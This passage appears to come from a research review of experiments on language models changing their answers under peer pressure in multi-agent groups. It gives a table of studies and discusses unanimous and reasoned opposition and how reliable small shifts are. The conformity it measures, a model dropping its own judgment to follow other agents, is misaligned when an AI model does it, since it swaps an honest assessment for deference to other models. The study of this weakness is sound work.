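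| *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, four small models | 0 | Six undecided peers | Three seeds | 63.0% flips | 25.3% | Yes |
| Laustsen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, sarcasm | Default | Fresh first answers | Ten per text | Influence score 0.86 | Under 0.2 from noise | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-122B, grant | 0.7 | Retest | 8 and 5 committees | Drift 1.68 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-122B, grant | 0.7 | Private reasoning | 8 and 5 committees | Drift 1.68 | 1.45 | Not shown |
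| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, grant | 0.7 | Retest | 8 and 5 committees | Drift 0.50 | 0.39 | Not shown |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 13 models, sorted list | 1.0 for models without reasoning | Independent agents | Eight worlds per model | Gini 0.79 | 0.45 | Yes |

The effect of unanimous opposition most clearly exceeds the solo baseline. Unanimous opposition moved small models by 38 points more than undecided peers did in one experiment and by 47 points more than a plain re-ask in another, far more than any plausible solo baseline could explain. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's finding that Gemini 1.5 Flash shifted only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed fits this pattern. Much of the evidence on unanimity comes from small models that answered without written reasoning, and the step-by-step results suggest the effect is weaker when models reason first.

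Reasoned opposition also has an effect beyond the solo baseline. Arguments about the question moved GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen further than empty text did, and Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasoning shifted Qwen3.5-9B's odds more than their bare answers did. Both conditions in these comparisons contain a peer, so neither sampling nor the request to reconsider can easily explain the difference.

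Average shifts of ten points or less are much less reliable. GPT-4o's excess of 9.9 points is real, but measuring it precisely took thousands of pairs, and it comes from questions on which the model's answers already varied. The share of answers changed was 9 points higher on average with divided peers than with undecided ones, but not in every model. An effect of this size can disappear or change sign with another model or a more closely matched no-peer condition, as it did for Qwen3-Plus and for most of the clones' drift.
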